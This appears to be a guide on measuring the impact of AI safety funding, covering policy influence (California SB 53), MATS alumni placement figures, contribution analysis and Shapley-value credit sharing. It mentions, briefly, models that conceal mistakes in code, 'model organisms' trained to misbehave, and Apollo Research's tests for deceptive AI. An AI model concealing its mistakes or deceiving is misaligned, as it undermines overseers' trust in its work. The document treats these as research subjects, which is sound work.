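The timing suggests that the report mattered, probably by showing what kind of law the governor would accept rather than as the source of the idea, which Wiener had been pursuing since 2024. If so, its use was partly symbolic, though it may still have made the difference between a signature and another veto.

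Other people did the daily work on the bills. The advocacy groups Encode AI, Economic Security Action California and the Secure AI Project sponsored SB 53. In California, a bill's sponsors help to draft it, find supporters and answer objections. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025. It already published a framework, so the law would require little change from it and would require its competitors to publish one too. In New York, Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes carried the RAISE Act.

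These tasks often have different funders. US tax law restricts how much charities may lobby and discourages private foundations from paying for lobbying directly, so advocates often run campaigns through separate organisations with separate donors. A research funder and a campaign donor can then both claim credit for the same law, and both may be right if the research funder claims to have contributed to its content and the campaign donor to its passage. An evaluator should record these as two claims because they need different evidence. Dated proposals and acknowledgements can help show whether the research influenced the content. The evaluator can assess the campaign's part in the passage only by learning who changed a vote or the governor's mind, and much of that happened in private briefings.

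The failure of SB 1047 also shows how much the result of an evaluation depends on its timing. In October 2024, a donor to that campaign could have pointed only to a vetoed bill. A year later, the same donor could argue that the veto had led to the working group, and that the working group had made SB 53 possible.

### Searching policy documents

Reference lists are the quickest thing to check. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) is a group of government institutes from nine countries and the EU. It completed its first joint guidance on testing AI in July 2026, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Searching the guidance turns up METR's example protocol for testing AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in several steps.

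NAAIMES (2026) lists subjects that the guidance does not cover in full. For one of these, the additional problems of testing agents, it refers readers to METR's protocol among other sources. Under the codes for system cards, this would be a background reference. The reference is useful because it shows a group of governments directing testers to a nonprofit's document, but it does not show that any institute follows the protocol.

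Consultation responses are a second source. When an agency asks for comments on a draft, it often publishes the replies, so the evaluator can see what a grantee asked for and when. For example, Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes the researchers' own recent findings on the reliability of AI agents. A response like this proves only that the grantee sent something, but the evaluator can look for signs of influence by comparing the draft with the final version. The case for influence is strong if the final version adds a recommendation that only the grantee's response had proposed, and weak if forty responses had proposed it.

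The NAAIMES guidance may contain a second trace of the Princeton work. It cites a paper by Rabanser and colleagues in the same sentence that mentions METR. If that is the research the Princeton group sent to NIST, the work appeared in government guidance within four months. CAISI represents the United States in the network, so its staff could have passed the paper on. But they or other members could also have found it independently of the consultation. An evaluator should ask whoever drafted that paragraph how they found the paper.

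Hearing records show which experts legislators invited and what they asked. An invitation is good evidence that someone noticed the grantee, but legislators also invite witnesses who will support a position they already hold. Legislators' questions are more revealing than the witness's opening statement. If a legislator asks how a particular test works and later proposes an amendment about it, the exchange probably influenced the amendment.

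Drafting history helps narrow down when an idea entered a text. The evaluator finds the first version that contains the clause and looks for what changed shortly before it, as with the July 2025 amendments to SB 53. In California, committee staff write an analysis of each bill that explains the problem, sometimes cites research, and lists the organisations for and against. These analyses are often more informative than the bill. For the EU Code, an evaluator can compare three published drafts with the final text.

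Checking all this by hand is slow, so many universities and funders use Overton, a commercial database of policy documents from governments, international bodies and think tanks. Overton extracts the references from each document and matches them to academic publications. A funder can enter its grantees' papers and get a list of the policy documents that cite them.

Overton counts think-tank reports as policy documents, so a "policy citation" may mean that one grantee has cited another. Filtering for government sources removes most of these citations. Overton's matching works best for journal articles with standard identifiers, so it is more likely to miss preprints, blog posts and software, which make up a good deal of AI safety research. It also cannot index documents that agencies never put online.

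Policy citations are also rare. In 2024, Fang, Dudek and colleagues searched Overton for citations to more than 18 million academic papers published between 2010 and 2019, and found that policy documents had cited only 3.9% of them. At that rate, a funder whose grantees had published 200 papers could expect policy documents to cite about eight. The rate varies widely by field and was highest for the social sciences and humanities, so a funder of AI policy research should compare its rate with that of similar policy research instead of the overall average. New papers also take time to collect policy citations, so a search one year after a grant ends will make almost any AI portfolio look unsuccessful.

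A missing citation is also weaker evidence that research had no influence when many policy documents cite no research at all, as with the Australian obesity policies that Newson and colleagues studied.

Statutes are especially unlikely to cite research. They set legal duties, and courts may have to interpret every phrase, so citing a study would raise questions such as whether a duty changes if later research contradicts the study. Legislators also have to agree only on the text, and their reasons for supporting it may differ. They give those reasons in speeches, committee papers and findings like those at the start of SB 53. EU laws put them in the numbered recitals before the articles. An Overton search that finds no citation in a statute therefore provides almost no evidence about whether research influenced it, and evaluators' time is better spent on the documents surrounding the law.

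### Measuring policy advocacy

Funders will probably miss the effects of policy work unless they look for them. Unlike a malaria programme, a policy grant produces no outcome that its staff will notice as they work, and methods for measuring political influence are much less established than those for measuring public health. A funder who doesn't look for evidence may conclude that policy grants do nothing only because nobody has checked.

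One proposal from within AI advocacy is to count things that a grantee can record as it works. These include meetings with politicians, events that a significant number of politicians attend, favourable coverage in the mainstream press, endorsements that congressional offices quote in their press releases, and edits to bills, weighted by their importance. For work aimed at the executive branch or the courts, a funder could count edits to regulations and executive orders, or judicial opinions that cite a grantee's legal brief.

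Most of these figures count activity rather than influence. A grantee can hold 50 meetings with congressional staff without changing anyone's mind. If the funder rewards meetings, the grantee will arrange more of them, and the easiest to get are with offices that already agree. Press coverage has a similar weakness, since an organisation can become well known for a position that no legislator adopts.

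The objection applies much less to the later items on the list. A meeting shows at most that someone noticed the grantee's work, and an endorsement in a press release shows that an office found the grantee's name useful, which may be symbolic use. But anyone can check an edit to a bill. If a grantee sent an office specific wording on a known date and the next version of the bill contained that wording, the evaluator has nearly conclusive evidence of uptake. Citations in judicial opinions are similarly strong evidence, because judges usually explain what they rely on.

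Someone who knows the subject has to rate the edits, because one changed definition can decide which companies a law covers, while twenty other edits only tidy the prose. The grantee should not do the rating alone. A funder should also check whether the edited clause is still there when the governor signs, since an edit matters only if it survives. Some of the most valuable advocacy leaves the text unchanged, because the grantee persuaded an office to drop a harmful amendment before it was published.

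The activity counts are still worth collecting, mainly for diagnosis. If a grantee had no meetings with the people who wrote a bill, its claim to have shaped the bill directly is much harder to believe. If it had many meetings and none of its proposals appeared in any draft, the funder can ask whether the proposals were weak, the timing was wrong or the grantee met with the wrong offices. It takes little work for the grantee to record the date, the office, what it asked for and which version of the bill was current, if it does so from the start. Reconstructing these records two years later is much harder, because congressional staff change jobs often and few will remember who first suggested a clause.

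## Counting grantees hired by AI companies and governments

Some research reaches a company or a government only when the person who did it goes to work there. Researchers know things that never get into their papers, such as which experiments failed and how to tell a real effect from a bug in the code, and they take this knowledge to their next job. A hire is also a stronger sign of what a company values than a citation is, because citing a paper is free and employing a researcher means paying a salary every year.

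Another reason funders count hires is that they pay for a lot of training. Asya Bergal writes in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that the Coefficient Giving team that funds such work gave away more than $150 million in 2025. Bergal argues that someone who gets an equally talented friend to spend a career on a problem has almost doubled their own lifetime impact. Training grants mainly produce trained people, so a funder that looks only for papers and software will miss most of what it paid for.

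### Where the 80% comes from

The largest programme of this kind is MATS, a fellowship that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors for about three months. In 2019, Coefficient Giving made a first grant of $250,000 to the student side project that became MATS. The first cohort had five fellows, and by early 2026, 446 people had been through the programme. The first grant may have made the later cohorts possible, but later money from Coefficient and several other donors paid for them, so dividing $250,000 by 446 would understate the cost per researcher.

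MATS reports that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security, but statements of the figure differ in which alumni they count and what work qualifies. In a 2025 call for applications, MATS gave the figure for alumni who had graduated before 2025. In the next call, it gave the figure for "alumni", with no cut-off date. In January 2026 Ryan Kidd, then co-director, said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* that 80% of all 446 alumni had gone on to "permanent jobs in AI safety". Two months later, Coefficient Giving wrote that MATS reports over 80% working full-time.

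About three quarters of fellows stay on for an extension of six months or more. Without the cut-off, a fellow still in the extension might count as working in AI safety without having found a job.

According to Kidd, the 80% in "permanent jobs" also include some independent researchers who live on grants from funders such as Coefficient. That may be a good outcome for the field, but no company or government has hired them. Including them is also slightly circular, since Coefficient can pay for someone's fellowship, pay them to carry on afterwards, and then count them among the fellowship's successes.

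It is unclear from these statements whether the figure comes from a survey or from looking people up, or what counts as safety work. MATS says that more than 200 alumni work at a list of organisations, but the list combines frontier developers, the UK AI Security Institute and nonprofits such as METR. Tracing uptake requires a separate count for each group.

The people who produce and repeat the figure also have a stake in it. The MATS team that analyses the programme's impact also selects its fellows. Kidd has written that an independent analysis by a capable team would be better than one by the programme or its funders. Alexander Berger, who wrote Coefficient's letter, discloses in it that his wife joined MATS in December 2025.

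*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* provides a rough outside check. Christopher Clay collected the LinkedIn profiles of 647 people from nine fellowships, including 218 from MATS, and estimated that about 80% of fellows still worked in AI safety. Clay had no formal definition of safety work and judged partly by eye. The data also leave out anyone who never mentioned the fellowship on LinkedIn, and people who have left the field have less reason to mention it. The estimate agrees with MATS's figure, but this is not very reassuring because both could be too high for similar reasons.

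Clay's data are more useful for measuring how much the programmes overlap. Of the 647 people, 139 had done at least one other fellowship, so a funder that supports several of these programmes and adds up their placements will count some people twice.

### The published alumni analysis

MATS has published the details behind an earlier version of the figure. In the first half of 2024, it surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from the winter of 2021–22 to the summer of 2023, and 72 of them (46%) responded. Of those 72, 49% had a job or internship in alignment or control (making AI systems do what people intend, or limiting the damage if they don't), and 29% were doing alignment research independently. These two groups make up the 78% in the report's summary. Any hires by companies or governments would be among the 49%, about 35 people, some of whom worked for nonprofits.

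According to the summary, 1.4% of respondents (one person) worked on AI capabilities, meaning work that makes models more powerful. The report originally listed five such alumni, but MATS corrected the list to three because two had not completed the programme in the period covered. Two of the remaining three had answered too late to be included in the statistics, but MATS listed them anyway "for full transparency".

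The three job descriptions show how hard the coding is. One person was on Anthropic's pretraining team, which handles the first and largest stage of building a model. Another worked on "alignment and pretraining" there. The third worked at a start-up incubator on companies meant to improve AI safety. A coder who saw only that last description would probably have called it safety work.

A later figure suggests that the survey missed people. In the LessWrong discussion of Bergal's essay, a commenter who calls MATS's graduates "our alumni" cites data that follow alumni over time and puts the ratio of safety roles to capabilities roles at 8 to 1. In the 2024 survey the ratio was 56 to 1, or 35 to 1 without the independent researchers. More alumni may have moved into capabilities since then, or those who had already moved may have been less likely to answer. If 80% of the 446 work in safety, a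 ratio of 8 to 1 would put about 45 in capabilities.

MATS also asked alumni what would have happened without the programme, but mostly about their publications. 78% of respondents (coincidentally the same figure) said a publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened otherwise. Combining the two answers hides how many chose "probably". On jobs, MATS asked how the programme had helped alumni get through hiring rounds. 49% said it had improved their research or technical skills, 38% said it had given them a credential that employers could recognise, and 8% said it had not contributed. Alumni who found the programme helpful in these ways may still think they would have found a similar job a year later without it.

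Some of the written answers are more useful than the percentages. A founder of the research organisation Timaeus thought that something like its research agenda would probably have emerged without MATS, but more than a year later. Another alumnus wrote that they would probably not have gone into technical research without MATS, and was less than 70% sure that the move was a change for the better.

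Bergal's team has also worked backwards from people who already did work it considered valuable, or seemed likely to. In 2023 it asked 329 of them for the four most important influences on their careers. Bergal reports that 60% named a programme or organisation that the team was funding, and that six people, or 2%, named MATS, which was less than two years old at the start of that year. Unlike an alumni survey, this design compares a fellowship with books, friends and everything else that shapes a career. But the team chose whom to ask and was evaluating its own grants.

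### What the missing answers could hide

More than half of the alumni did not answer MATS's 2024 survey, and those who had left the field were probably less likely to respond. An evaluator can calculate how much this could affect the results by assuming first that none of the nonrespondents work in safety, and then that all of them do.

In a hypothetical survey of 446 alumni, only 123 answer, and 98 of them (80%) say they work in safety. Whether the 323 who didn't answer work in safety is unknown.

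lowest possible share = 98 / 446 = 22%

highest possible share = (98 + 323) / 446 = 94%

Both extremes are very unlikely, but the survey alone can't rule out anything in between. The gap between the two figures, 72 percentage points, is the share of alumni who didn't answer. An ordinary margin of error doesn't account for these missing answers. If the programme had picked 123 people at random and all had answered, the margin would have been about 6 points either way.

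The same calculation for the real 2024 survey gives a narrower range, because a larger share of alumni answered. Of roughly 157 alumni, 72 responded, and about 56 of those worked on alignment, so the true share of alumni working on alignment was between 36% and 90%.

The cheapest way to narrow such a range is to look up some of the people who did not answer. Suppose that the hypothetical programme draws 60 of its 323 silent alumni at random, finds all of them through staff pages and professional profiles, and learns that 30 work in safety. Its best estimate for all 446 is then

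(98 + 0.5 × 323) / 446 = 58%

give or take about 8 points. A few days of searching would have replaced an impressive but nearly meaningless 80% with a lower figure that a funder could rely on. The sample has to be random, though, and the programme has to keep looking for the people who are hard to find, because they are the likeliest to have left.

### What a job title leaves out

Even a complete list of employers would not show what people do there. MATS followed up with the 36 fellows who took part in its 2024 extension, and 18 answered about five months after it ended. According to MATS, 61% were working full-time on AI safety and another 22% were doing some safety-related work, so the success rate was 61% or 83%, depending on whether the second group counts. Three of the 18 had no job or funding.

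Several of these fellows had hoped to join a frontier developer. MATS reports that mentors thought 41% of the 56 fellows they evaluated could get an offer from a company's safety team. In the follow-up, MATS found no clear case of a fellow who had planned to join a frontier developer and then did so. One other fellow did join one, in a technical role unrelated to safety. A funder counting hires by frontier developers would have recorded that fellow as the cohort's only success.

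Such cases also occur outside MATS. Clay estimated that about 30 of the 647 fellows, or 4.5%, worked at frontier developers but not on their safety teams.

A job on a safety team does not prove that anyone used the person's earlier research. The company may have hired a grantee for their engineering skill and assigned them a different problem. Companies also tend to separate safety research from building safeguards into products, and often give the safeguard work to engineers they already employ, so a former grantee could spend years on a safety research team without affecting a released model.

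The evaluator also needs to consider who would have got the job otherwise. Kidd says that hiring managers at safety organisations have the money and the need but rarely find applicants who meet their bar. If so, a strong fellow fills a post that would have stayed empty. But MATS also describes more researchers looking for safety jobs than there are jobs, in which case a hire may only have displaced the next candidate. Both can be true for different posts. The evaluator can ask the hiring manager what would have happened if the candidate had turned the job down, which is easier to answer than most questions about what a grant changed.

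### Gain or loss

People who count hires as a success point out that developers make the decisions that matter. An employee can examine unreleased models and private code, and can object to a plan before the company announces it, while outsiders usually learn of the plan afterwards, if at all.

The usual worry is that a programme will also supply people who make AI more powerful. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion replied with a hypothetical example in which a programme adds 500 people each to a pool of 10,000 capabilities researchers and a pool of 1,000 safety researchers. The ratio of capabilities to safety researchers falls from 10:1 to 7:1, so safety researchers make up a larger share of the total even though half the graduates went into capabilities work.

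This argument is weak by itself because the ratio may not determine the risk. The harm an extra capabilities researcher does, compared with the good an extra safety researcher does, matters more. At 8 safety hires for each capabilities hire, the programme does more good than harm unless the harm per capabilities researcher is more than eight times the good per safety researcher. The commenter who gave the 8 to 1 figure thinks the programme would break even at closer to one safety researcher for every 100 in capabilities, but allows that it might be one for every 10. Others in the discussion would give very different break-even ratios, and nobody has measured the real one.

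One critic of hiring by frontier developers hoped that recent recruitment would bring the companies few new employees and called that "a plus not a minus". On this view, where someone works matters more than what they are hired to do, because a company that profits from more powerful models will pull its staff's work, and perhaps their opinions, toward building them. Another critic argued that safety work itself can speed up development if it makes models just reliable enough to deploy.

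Each hire also takes a person out of the independent field. Kidd estimates that a junior engineer at a frontier developer might earn around $350,000, compared with perhaps $100,000 to $170,000 for a research scientist at FAR.AI, although METR pays more than $300,000 for most roles. Coefficient itself competes with AI companies for staff. An outside tester who joins a developer brings knowledge of how to find its models' faults, but can no longer publish those faults as an outsider. METR could publish its disagreements with Anthropic's risk report because its staff did not work for Anthropic.

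These objections are weaker when the employer is a government. A government institute has no model to sell, and it often lacks the technical staff to question what companies tell it. Joseph Bloom, who wrote SAE Lens, now leads work on model transparency at the UK AI Security Institute, according to MATS. His move hardly seems like a defection, although it still means one fewer independent researcher.

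Whether a hire by an AI company is a gain depends on the role, what the person would have done otherwise, and how much one trusts the company. Funders disagree about how much to trust these companies, so a single total is of little use to them. A programme would do better to report separate numbers for company safety teams, other company roles, governments, nonprofits, universities, independent researchers on grants, and people it could not find. Readers could then decide for themselves whether to count jobs at frontier developers as gains or harms.

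### Following a method through a person

A hire is evidence of uptake when the evaluator can show that the person brought a method to the new employer. To show this, the evaluator needs to compare what the person and the employer each did before and after the move. Suppose Developer A hires the PhD student in the hypothetical university group who wrote the scoring rule for the group's test of concealed mistakes.

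| | Before the hire | After the hire |
|---|---|---|
| The student | Publishes the scoring rule with the group | Appears as a co-author on Developer A's report about concealed mistakes |
| Developer A | Reads a sample of each model's code by hand | Scores every new model with the same rule |
| Developer B, which hired nobody from the group | Has no such test | Has no such test |

This pattern would be good evidence that the student brought the test to Developer A, but changing one cell would change that conclusion. If Developer B had started using the rule in the same month, both companies might just have read the paper. If Developer A had been using the rule before the student arrived, the uptake would have come before the hire and might be the reason for it. The funder could then claim uptake of the test, but not that the hire caused it.

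Evidence for the "before" column is usually public, in papers, a thesis or a code repository. For the "after" column, the evaluator can check contributor lists, public code and company papers that name the person as an author. A distinctive detail, such as a reused file, is stronger evidence of copying than a shared topic.

With MATS, the evaluator also has to check whether a fellow brought a method to the company or learned it from the company, because some mentors work at frontier developers. A fellow can learn a company's method from one of its employees and then take a job there. In the 2024 survey, one alumnus told MATS about plans to join Evan Hubinger's team at Anthropic to work on "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study the misbehaviour. Hubinger's team presumably had this method already, so it would gain a valuable researcher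 who could apply the method but would not take up anything new from the fellowship.

People who start organisations are easier to follow than people who join them. Bergal recounts that Marius Hobbhahn took part in MATS in early 2023, decided that deceptive AI was the biggest problem and that nobody was building tests for it, and founded Apollo Research. Hobbhahn says that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS", a quotation MATS uses to attract applicants. Apollo publishes under its own name, so an evaluator can look for its tests in system cards. A count of hires would omit Hobbhahn and the other founders, who make up about 10% of MATS's alumni.

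The best source on a grantee's work inside a company is usually the grantee, who may have signed an agreement not to discuss it. A fellowship can partly get around this by recording, on each fellow's last day, which methods they worked on and which of those their mentor's employer already used. A year later, it can ask the fellow whether colleagues at their new job use any of those methods. An employer is more likely to permit a yes-or-no answer than a description. The fellowship should ask about colleagues because a method that only the former fellow uses will probably disappear when they leave.

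## Working out how much was due to the grant

Suppose the invented university group can prove its claim, and Developer A has run the group's concealment test on every new model since March 2026. The funder now knows that a frontier developer routinely uses work it paid for, but it doesn't know what the grant changed. That depends on three questions:

- Did the research contribute to the change, in the sense of being one of its causes?
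- Would the change have come anyway, and if so, when?
- Would the research have happened without this funder?

A developer or government may use funded research even if the grant made little difference. Developer A may have taken the test straight from the group's paper when its own staff were two months from finishing an equivalent. Or perhaps nobody else was working on such a test, but two other foundations had offered to pay for it. Attribution means assigning a change, or a share of it, to a particular grant. It requires estimating the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the research or without the grant.

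### Contribution analysis

John Mayne, an evaluation adviser who had worked for Canada's auditor general, developed contribution analysis for programmes that nobody can test with an experiment. ILAC's *Contribution Analysis*, a brief that Mayne wrote in 2008 for an agricultural research initiative, sets out six steps. Applied to the concealment test, they look like this:

1. State the question and how much confidence the answer needs. Mayne warns that "how much of this did we cause?" may have no meaningful answer when many factors were at work, and that "is it reasonable to conclude that we made a difference?" usually does. The evaluator also checks that the claimed effect is plausible for a grant of this size.
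2. Write down the theory of change, including its assumptions and risks. Here, the paper had to reach Developer A's testing team, the team had to prefer the test to reading code by hand, and it had to keep running the test after the first trial. The evaluator also lists other factors that could have led to the same result.
3. Gather the evidence that already exists on the results, the assumptions and the other factors.
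4. Assemble the story and look for its weak links. An email may prove that the team read the paper, while nothing explains why it changed its procedure.
5. Collect new evidence where the story is weak, for example by interviewing the person who approved the change.
6. Revise the story, and return to step 4 if it is still weak.

Mayne accepts a claim of contribution if the theory is sound, the programme did what it planned, the expected chain of results occurred, and the evaluator has either ruled out other factors or acknowledged their share. The last condition is easy to overlook because a chain of confirmed links looks convincing by itself. The group published, the team read the paper, and the testing began, but all of this would also be true if Developer A had started testing because a large customer insisted on it.

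The analysis can stop at different points along the chain. In the simplest version, the evaluator confirms only that the programme delivered its outputs and relies on the theory for the rest. Mayne gives the example of vaccination, where counting the injections is enough if earlier programmes have shown that the vaccine works. Very few AI safety methods have that kind of record, so a funder has to check at least that the developer changed what it does.

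Mayne's *Making causal claims* defines a programme as having "made a difference" if it was a necessary part of a package of causes that together were sufficient for the result. The programme by itself is usually neither necessary nor sufficient. At Developer A, the package might be the group's test, an existing worry about concealed mistakes, and an engineer with a free week. In that case, the test was a cause even if a different package would have produced the same change a few months later. Contribution analysis can therefore show that the research mattered without showing how long Developer A would have waited for an alternative.

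### Rival explanations

Much of the work lies in the search for other causes, each of which would leave different evidence.

| Rival explanation | What the evaluator would expect to find |
|---|---|
| The company's own parallel work | Staff papers, code or job advertisements on the subject from before the research reached the company |
| Commercial need | Competitors that never saw the research made the same change, and the change helps to sell the product |
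| Regulation | The change came just before a legal deadline and covers little beyond what the law requires |
| A public incident | The change followed the incident within weeks and addresses that particular failure |
| Other researchers | The details match another group's version more closely |

Regulation needs extra care because funded work may have shaped it. If a company publishes a safety framework in 2026 because California requires it, METR's proposal may still have contributed by influencing the law.

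People have disagreed about whether commercial need alone would have led companies to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge a model's answers and training makes the kinds of answer they prefer more likely. Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 as safety research, and it was later used to train ChatGPT. No outside grant was involved, but both sides were unusually explicit about what would have happened without this work. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano argued that other people would have developed RLHF eventually, and that training on examples of good answers worked nearly as well. A critic replied in the comments that no other company focused on capabilities had built its own version, apart from Anthropic, which employed many of the same people. If commercial need had been enough, other companies should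 have developed RLHF independently.

The critic applied the right test, although the absence of rivals over a year or two is weak evidence about a longer period. Christiano was also right to compare RLHF with the next-best method instead of with nothing. The critic later offered evidence on that comparison by citing Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, which behaved much worse than ChatGPT and which one commenter guessed had been trained without RLHF.

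The critic also recalled RLHF researchers saying, before ChatGPT, that the work would probably not happen without them. Funders should watch for this kind of inconsistency in their own reports. If they take credit for a method because nobody else would have developed it, they cannot also excuse its harms by saying that somebody else would have.

The disagreement shrank when both sides used numbers. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, the critic had attributed about $10 billion of AI investment to ChatGPT, and Christiano called that unreasonable. But the critic was counting total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion, and Christiano was happy to accept an increase of 2–5% of that total. They still disagreed about how much this accelerated advanced AI, which Christiano put at 1 to 4 weeks and the critic at 8 to 16.

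### An estimate in months of use

For a safety method, a convenient unit is the number of extra months in which a developer uses it. Suppose Developer A uses the concealment test throughout a 36-month window. The evaluator judges that, without the group's research, there is a 70% chance that an equivalent test would have arrived 9 months late and a 30% chance that none would have arrived in the window. The research then adds, on average:

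0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 36 = 6.3 + 10.8 = 17.1 months

Now suppose there is a 0.6 probability that another funder would have paid for the same research at once. The grant makes a difference only in the remaining cases:

(1 − 0.6) × 17.1 = 6.8 months

The figure of 6.8 months is an average over very different possibilities. There is a 60% chance that the grant added nothing, a 28% chance that it added 9 months, and a 12% chance that it added all 36. Nearly two thirds of the average comes from the least likely case.

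All the inputs are guesses, so the evaluator should change them one at a time to see which matter.

| Input changed | Research adds (months) | Grant adds (months) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1 | 6.8 |
| Chance of another funder: 0.3 instead of 0.6 | 17.1 | 12.0 |
| Chance of another funder: 0.9 | 17.1 | 1.7 |
| Chance that no equivalent arrives: 10% instead of 30% | 11.7 | 4.7 |
| Chance that no equivalent arrives: 50% | 22.5 | 9.0 |
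| Delay: 3 months instead of 9 | 12.9 | 5.2 |
| Delay: 18 months | 23.4 | 9.4 |
| Window: 18 months instead of 36 | 11.7 | 4.7 |
| Window: 60 months | 24.3 | 9.7 |

The grant's estimated effect depends most on the chance that another funder would have supported the work. Raising that chance from 0.3 to 0.9 cuts the effect by a factor of seven, while none of the other changes in the table much more than doubles it. For this grant, evaluators would learn more by calling other foundations than by studying the developer, where they tend to spend their time.

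The window's length should depend on how long the method stays useful. Anthropic called Cybench saturated about 18 months after it was published, so a 36-month window would give too much credit to a benchmark like that one.

The estimate also depends on the other funder paying at once. If that funder would have paid six months later, the grant would still have brought the test forward by six months in those cases, and its average effect would rise to 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 17.1 = 10.4 months.

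The inputs also tend to move together, because a fashionable topic attracts both other funders and other researchers. Suppose that a fashionable topic has a 90% chance of another funder and a 10% chance that no equivalent work arrives, and that these chances are 30% and 50% for a neglected topic. A grant then adds 1.2 months on the fashionable topic and 15.8 months on the neglected one. A funder that applied the average inputs to both would miss this thirteenfold difference.

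The calculation also assumes that the research contributed. If the evaluator is 72% sure of that, the estimate falls from 6.8 months to 4.9.

### Would someone else have paid?

The grantee can usually provide the best evidence by saying which other funders it had applied to, how they responded, and what it would have done without the grant. A written offer from another funder is much stronger evidence than a recollection that "others were interested".

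The size and subject of a grant also help in judging whether someone else would have funded the work. Stan reports that Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant. Hardly any other AI safety funder could have replaced that much quickly, whereas dozens of people could replace a $25,000 grant. Coefficient Giving has also said that its largest partner, Good Ventures, chooses not to support some work, including that of some conservative groups working on AI policy. A donor who funds such a group is less likely to be paying for something Good Ventures would otherwise have funded.

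Large funders can also be slow. Coefficient admits that it was late to act on the growing value of technical safety work, and was glad that a smaller fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, was already paying for some of it. An early grant from a small fund may therefore have made research happen sooner, even if Coefficient would eventually have funded it.

Potential funders' wealth often depends on the same companies. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, points out that safety funding depends heavily on the wealth of frontier developers' employees and on the OpenAI Foundation, and suspects that other major donors have also invested heavily in AI. Anthropic's stock market listing should make a replacement funder easier to find, but a crash in AI companies' value would leave most potential funders with less to give at the same time. An evaluator should judge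 whether a replacement was likely from the conditions at the time of the grant, since a donor who is rich in 2026 may have had nothing to give in 2023.

A grant that replaces another funder's money still has some benefit, because that funder can spend the money on something else. In the 36-month example, suppose the other funder spent it on a project half as valuable as the concealment test. That would add 0.6 × 0.5 × 17.1, or 5.1 months of benefit, and bring the grant's total to about 12. The funder that made the grant can include this benefit only if it has some idea of what the other funder did with the money.

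### Three funders, one result

Shared projects raise a different problem, because their results may be counted more than once. If funders X, Y and Z give equal amounts to a project and a developer adopts the method it produces, each funder may report the whole result as its own.

If the project needed all three grants, each funder can truthfully claim the whole result, because the project would have failed without its grant. The three claims add up to three times the actual result. If any two grants would have been enough, the project would have survived the loss of any one, so no single grant made a difference. The claims then add up to zero, even though the method exists and the developer uses it.

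The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, divides credit among the funders so that their shares always add up to exactly the total. If the funders join one at a time, all the credit goes to the one whose arrival makes the project possible. Each funder's share is its average credit over every possible order of joining.

| Order of joining | Credit if all three are needed | Credit if any two suffice |
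|---|---|---|
| X, Y, Z | Z | Y |
| X, Z, Y | Y | Z |
| Y, X, Z | Z | X |
| Y, Z, X | X | Z |
| Z, X, Y | Y | X |
| Z, Y, X | X | Y |

In both columns, each funder gets the credit in two of the six orders, so its share is a third. The shares differ when one funder is harder to replace than the others. If the project needed X and either Y or Z, X would get two thirds and Y and Z would get a sixth each.

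*Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) recommends that philanthropists use the Shapley value to assign credit, and illustrates it with the invention of calculus. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus independently, so the world would have had it even if one of them hadn't. A purely counterfactual account therefore gives neither any credit, while the Shapley value gives each of them half.

The counterfactual is the better guide, though, for deciding where to give next. If Y and Z have already committed and two grants suffice, X should spend its money elsewhere, whatever its share of the credit would be. Choosing projects by Shapley value, as Sempere proposes, can lead funders to a worse choice. Suppose X can join a project worth 12 months of use that Y will fund in any case, or pay for one worth 5 months that nobody else will fund. X's Shapley value is 6 months for the first project and 5 for the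 second, so X would choose the first. The two funders would then produce 12 months of use together, 5 fewer than if X had chosen the second.

Sempere is right that counterfactual reasoning also fails when funders decide separately. In one example, two donors can each produce 10 units of good alone, or 15 by pooling their money. Each sees that joining the other would add 15, so both join, and they produce 15 units in total instead of 20. They could avoid this by talking to each other and comparing the totals.

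Shared funding of this kind is common in AI safety. Coefficient writes that many of its top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from a single source, so a dollar from another donor can allow Good Ventures to give about a dollar more. The donor and Good Ventures can then each claim two dollars' worth of work.

The Shapley value is most useful in retrospect, when several funders want to report results without counting them twice. Even then, the answer depends on who counts as a participant. If the grantee and the developer were also indispensable, counting them reduces each of the three funders' shares from a third to a fifth. In another of Sempere's examples, a charity that sends vaccination reminders gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations when the government counts as one participant, but about 45,000 for the same work when it counts as ten agencies. Funders that want to divide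 credit should therefore agree on the list of participants before calculating shares.

### When the adopting company also pays

A company that uses the research may also have helped to fund it. Anthropic and OpenAI both back the Alignment Project, and either could use what the funded projects produce. OpenAI's £5.6 million was nearly half of the new money that the UK AI Security Institute announced with the first grants.

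Suppose OpenAI begins to train its models with the optimiser that Silverstein and Ganguli are testing. It would be fairly easy to establish that their research contributed, since OpenAI has less reason to be secretive about research it helped to fund. It would be harder to establish what would have happened without the grant, because OpenAI might have developed something similar in-house or paid the two researchers directly. Its funding of the project is only weak evidence that it would have done either, because expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the proposals, and OpenAI may have had no particular interest in this one.

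If the optimiser gives OpenAI 20 extra months of use, and OpenAI would have managed 12 of those months without public money, the public money added 8. The Shapley value credits the public funders with only 4 months and OpenAI with 16, because the method has no benefit unless OpenAI adopts it. For a government deciding whether to fund more work like this, 8 is the relevant number. The grant was worthwhile partly because OpenAI was willing to use the result, but the government doesn't have to subtract credit for that.

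The grant's contribution probably varies with the research topic. A developer has its own reasons to make training more predictable, because failed training runs are expensive, but it has much less reason to pay for a test that might embarrass it. Public money is therefore more likely to make a difference when it funds research on such tests.

The public funders should also ask where the company's money would otherwise have gone. If OpenAI had already set aside £5.6 million for outside safety research, the Alignment Project redirected it. If the project persuaded OpenAI to spend money it would have used on products, the public funders can claim credit for that even if OpenAI never adopts any of the results. Internal budget documents would settle the question, but an outsider is unlikely to see them.

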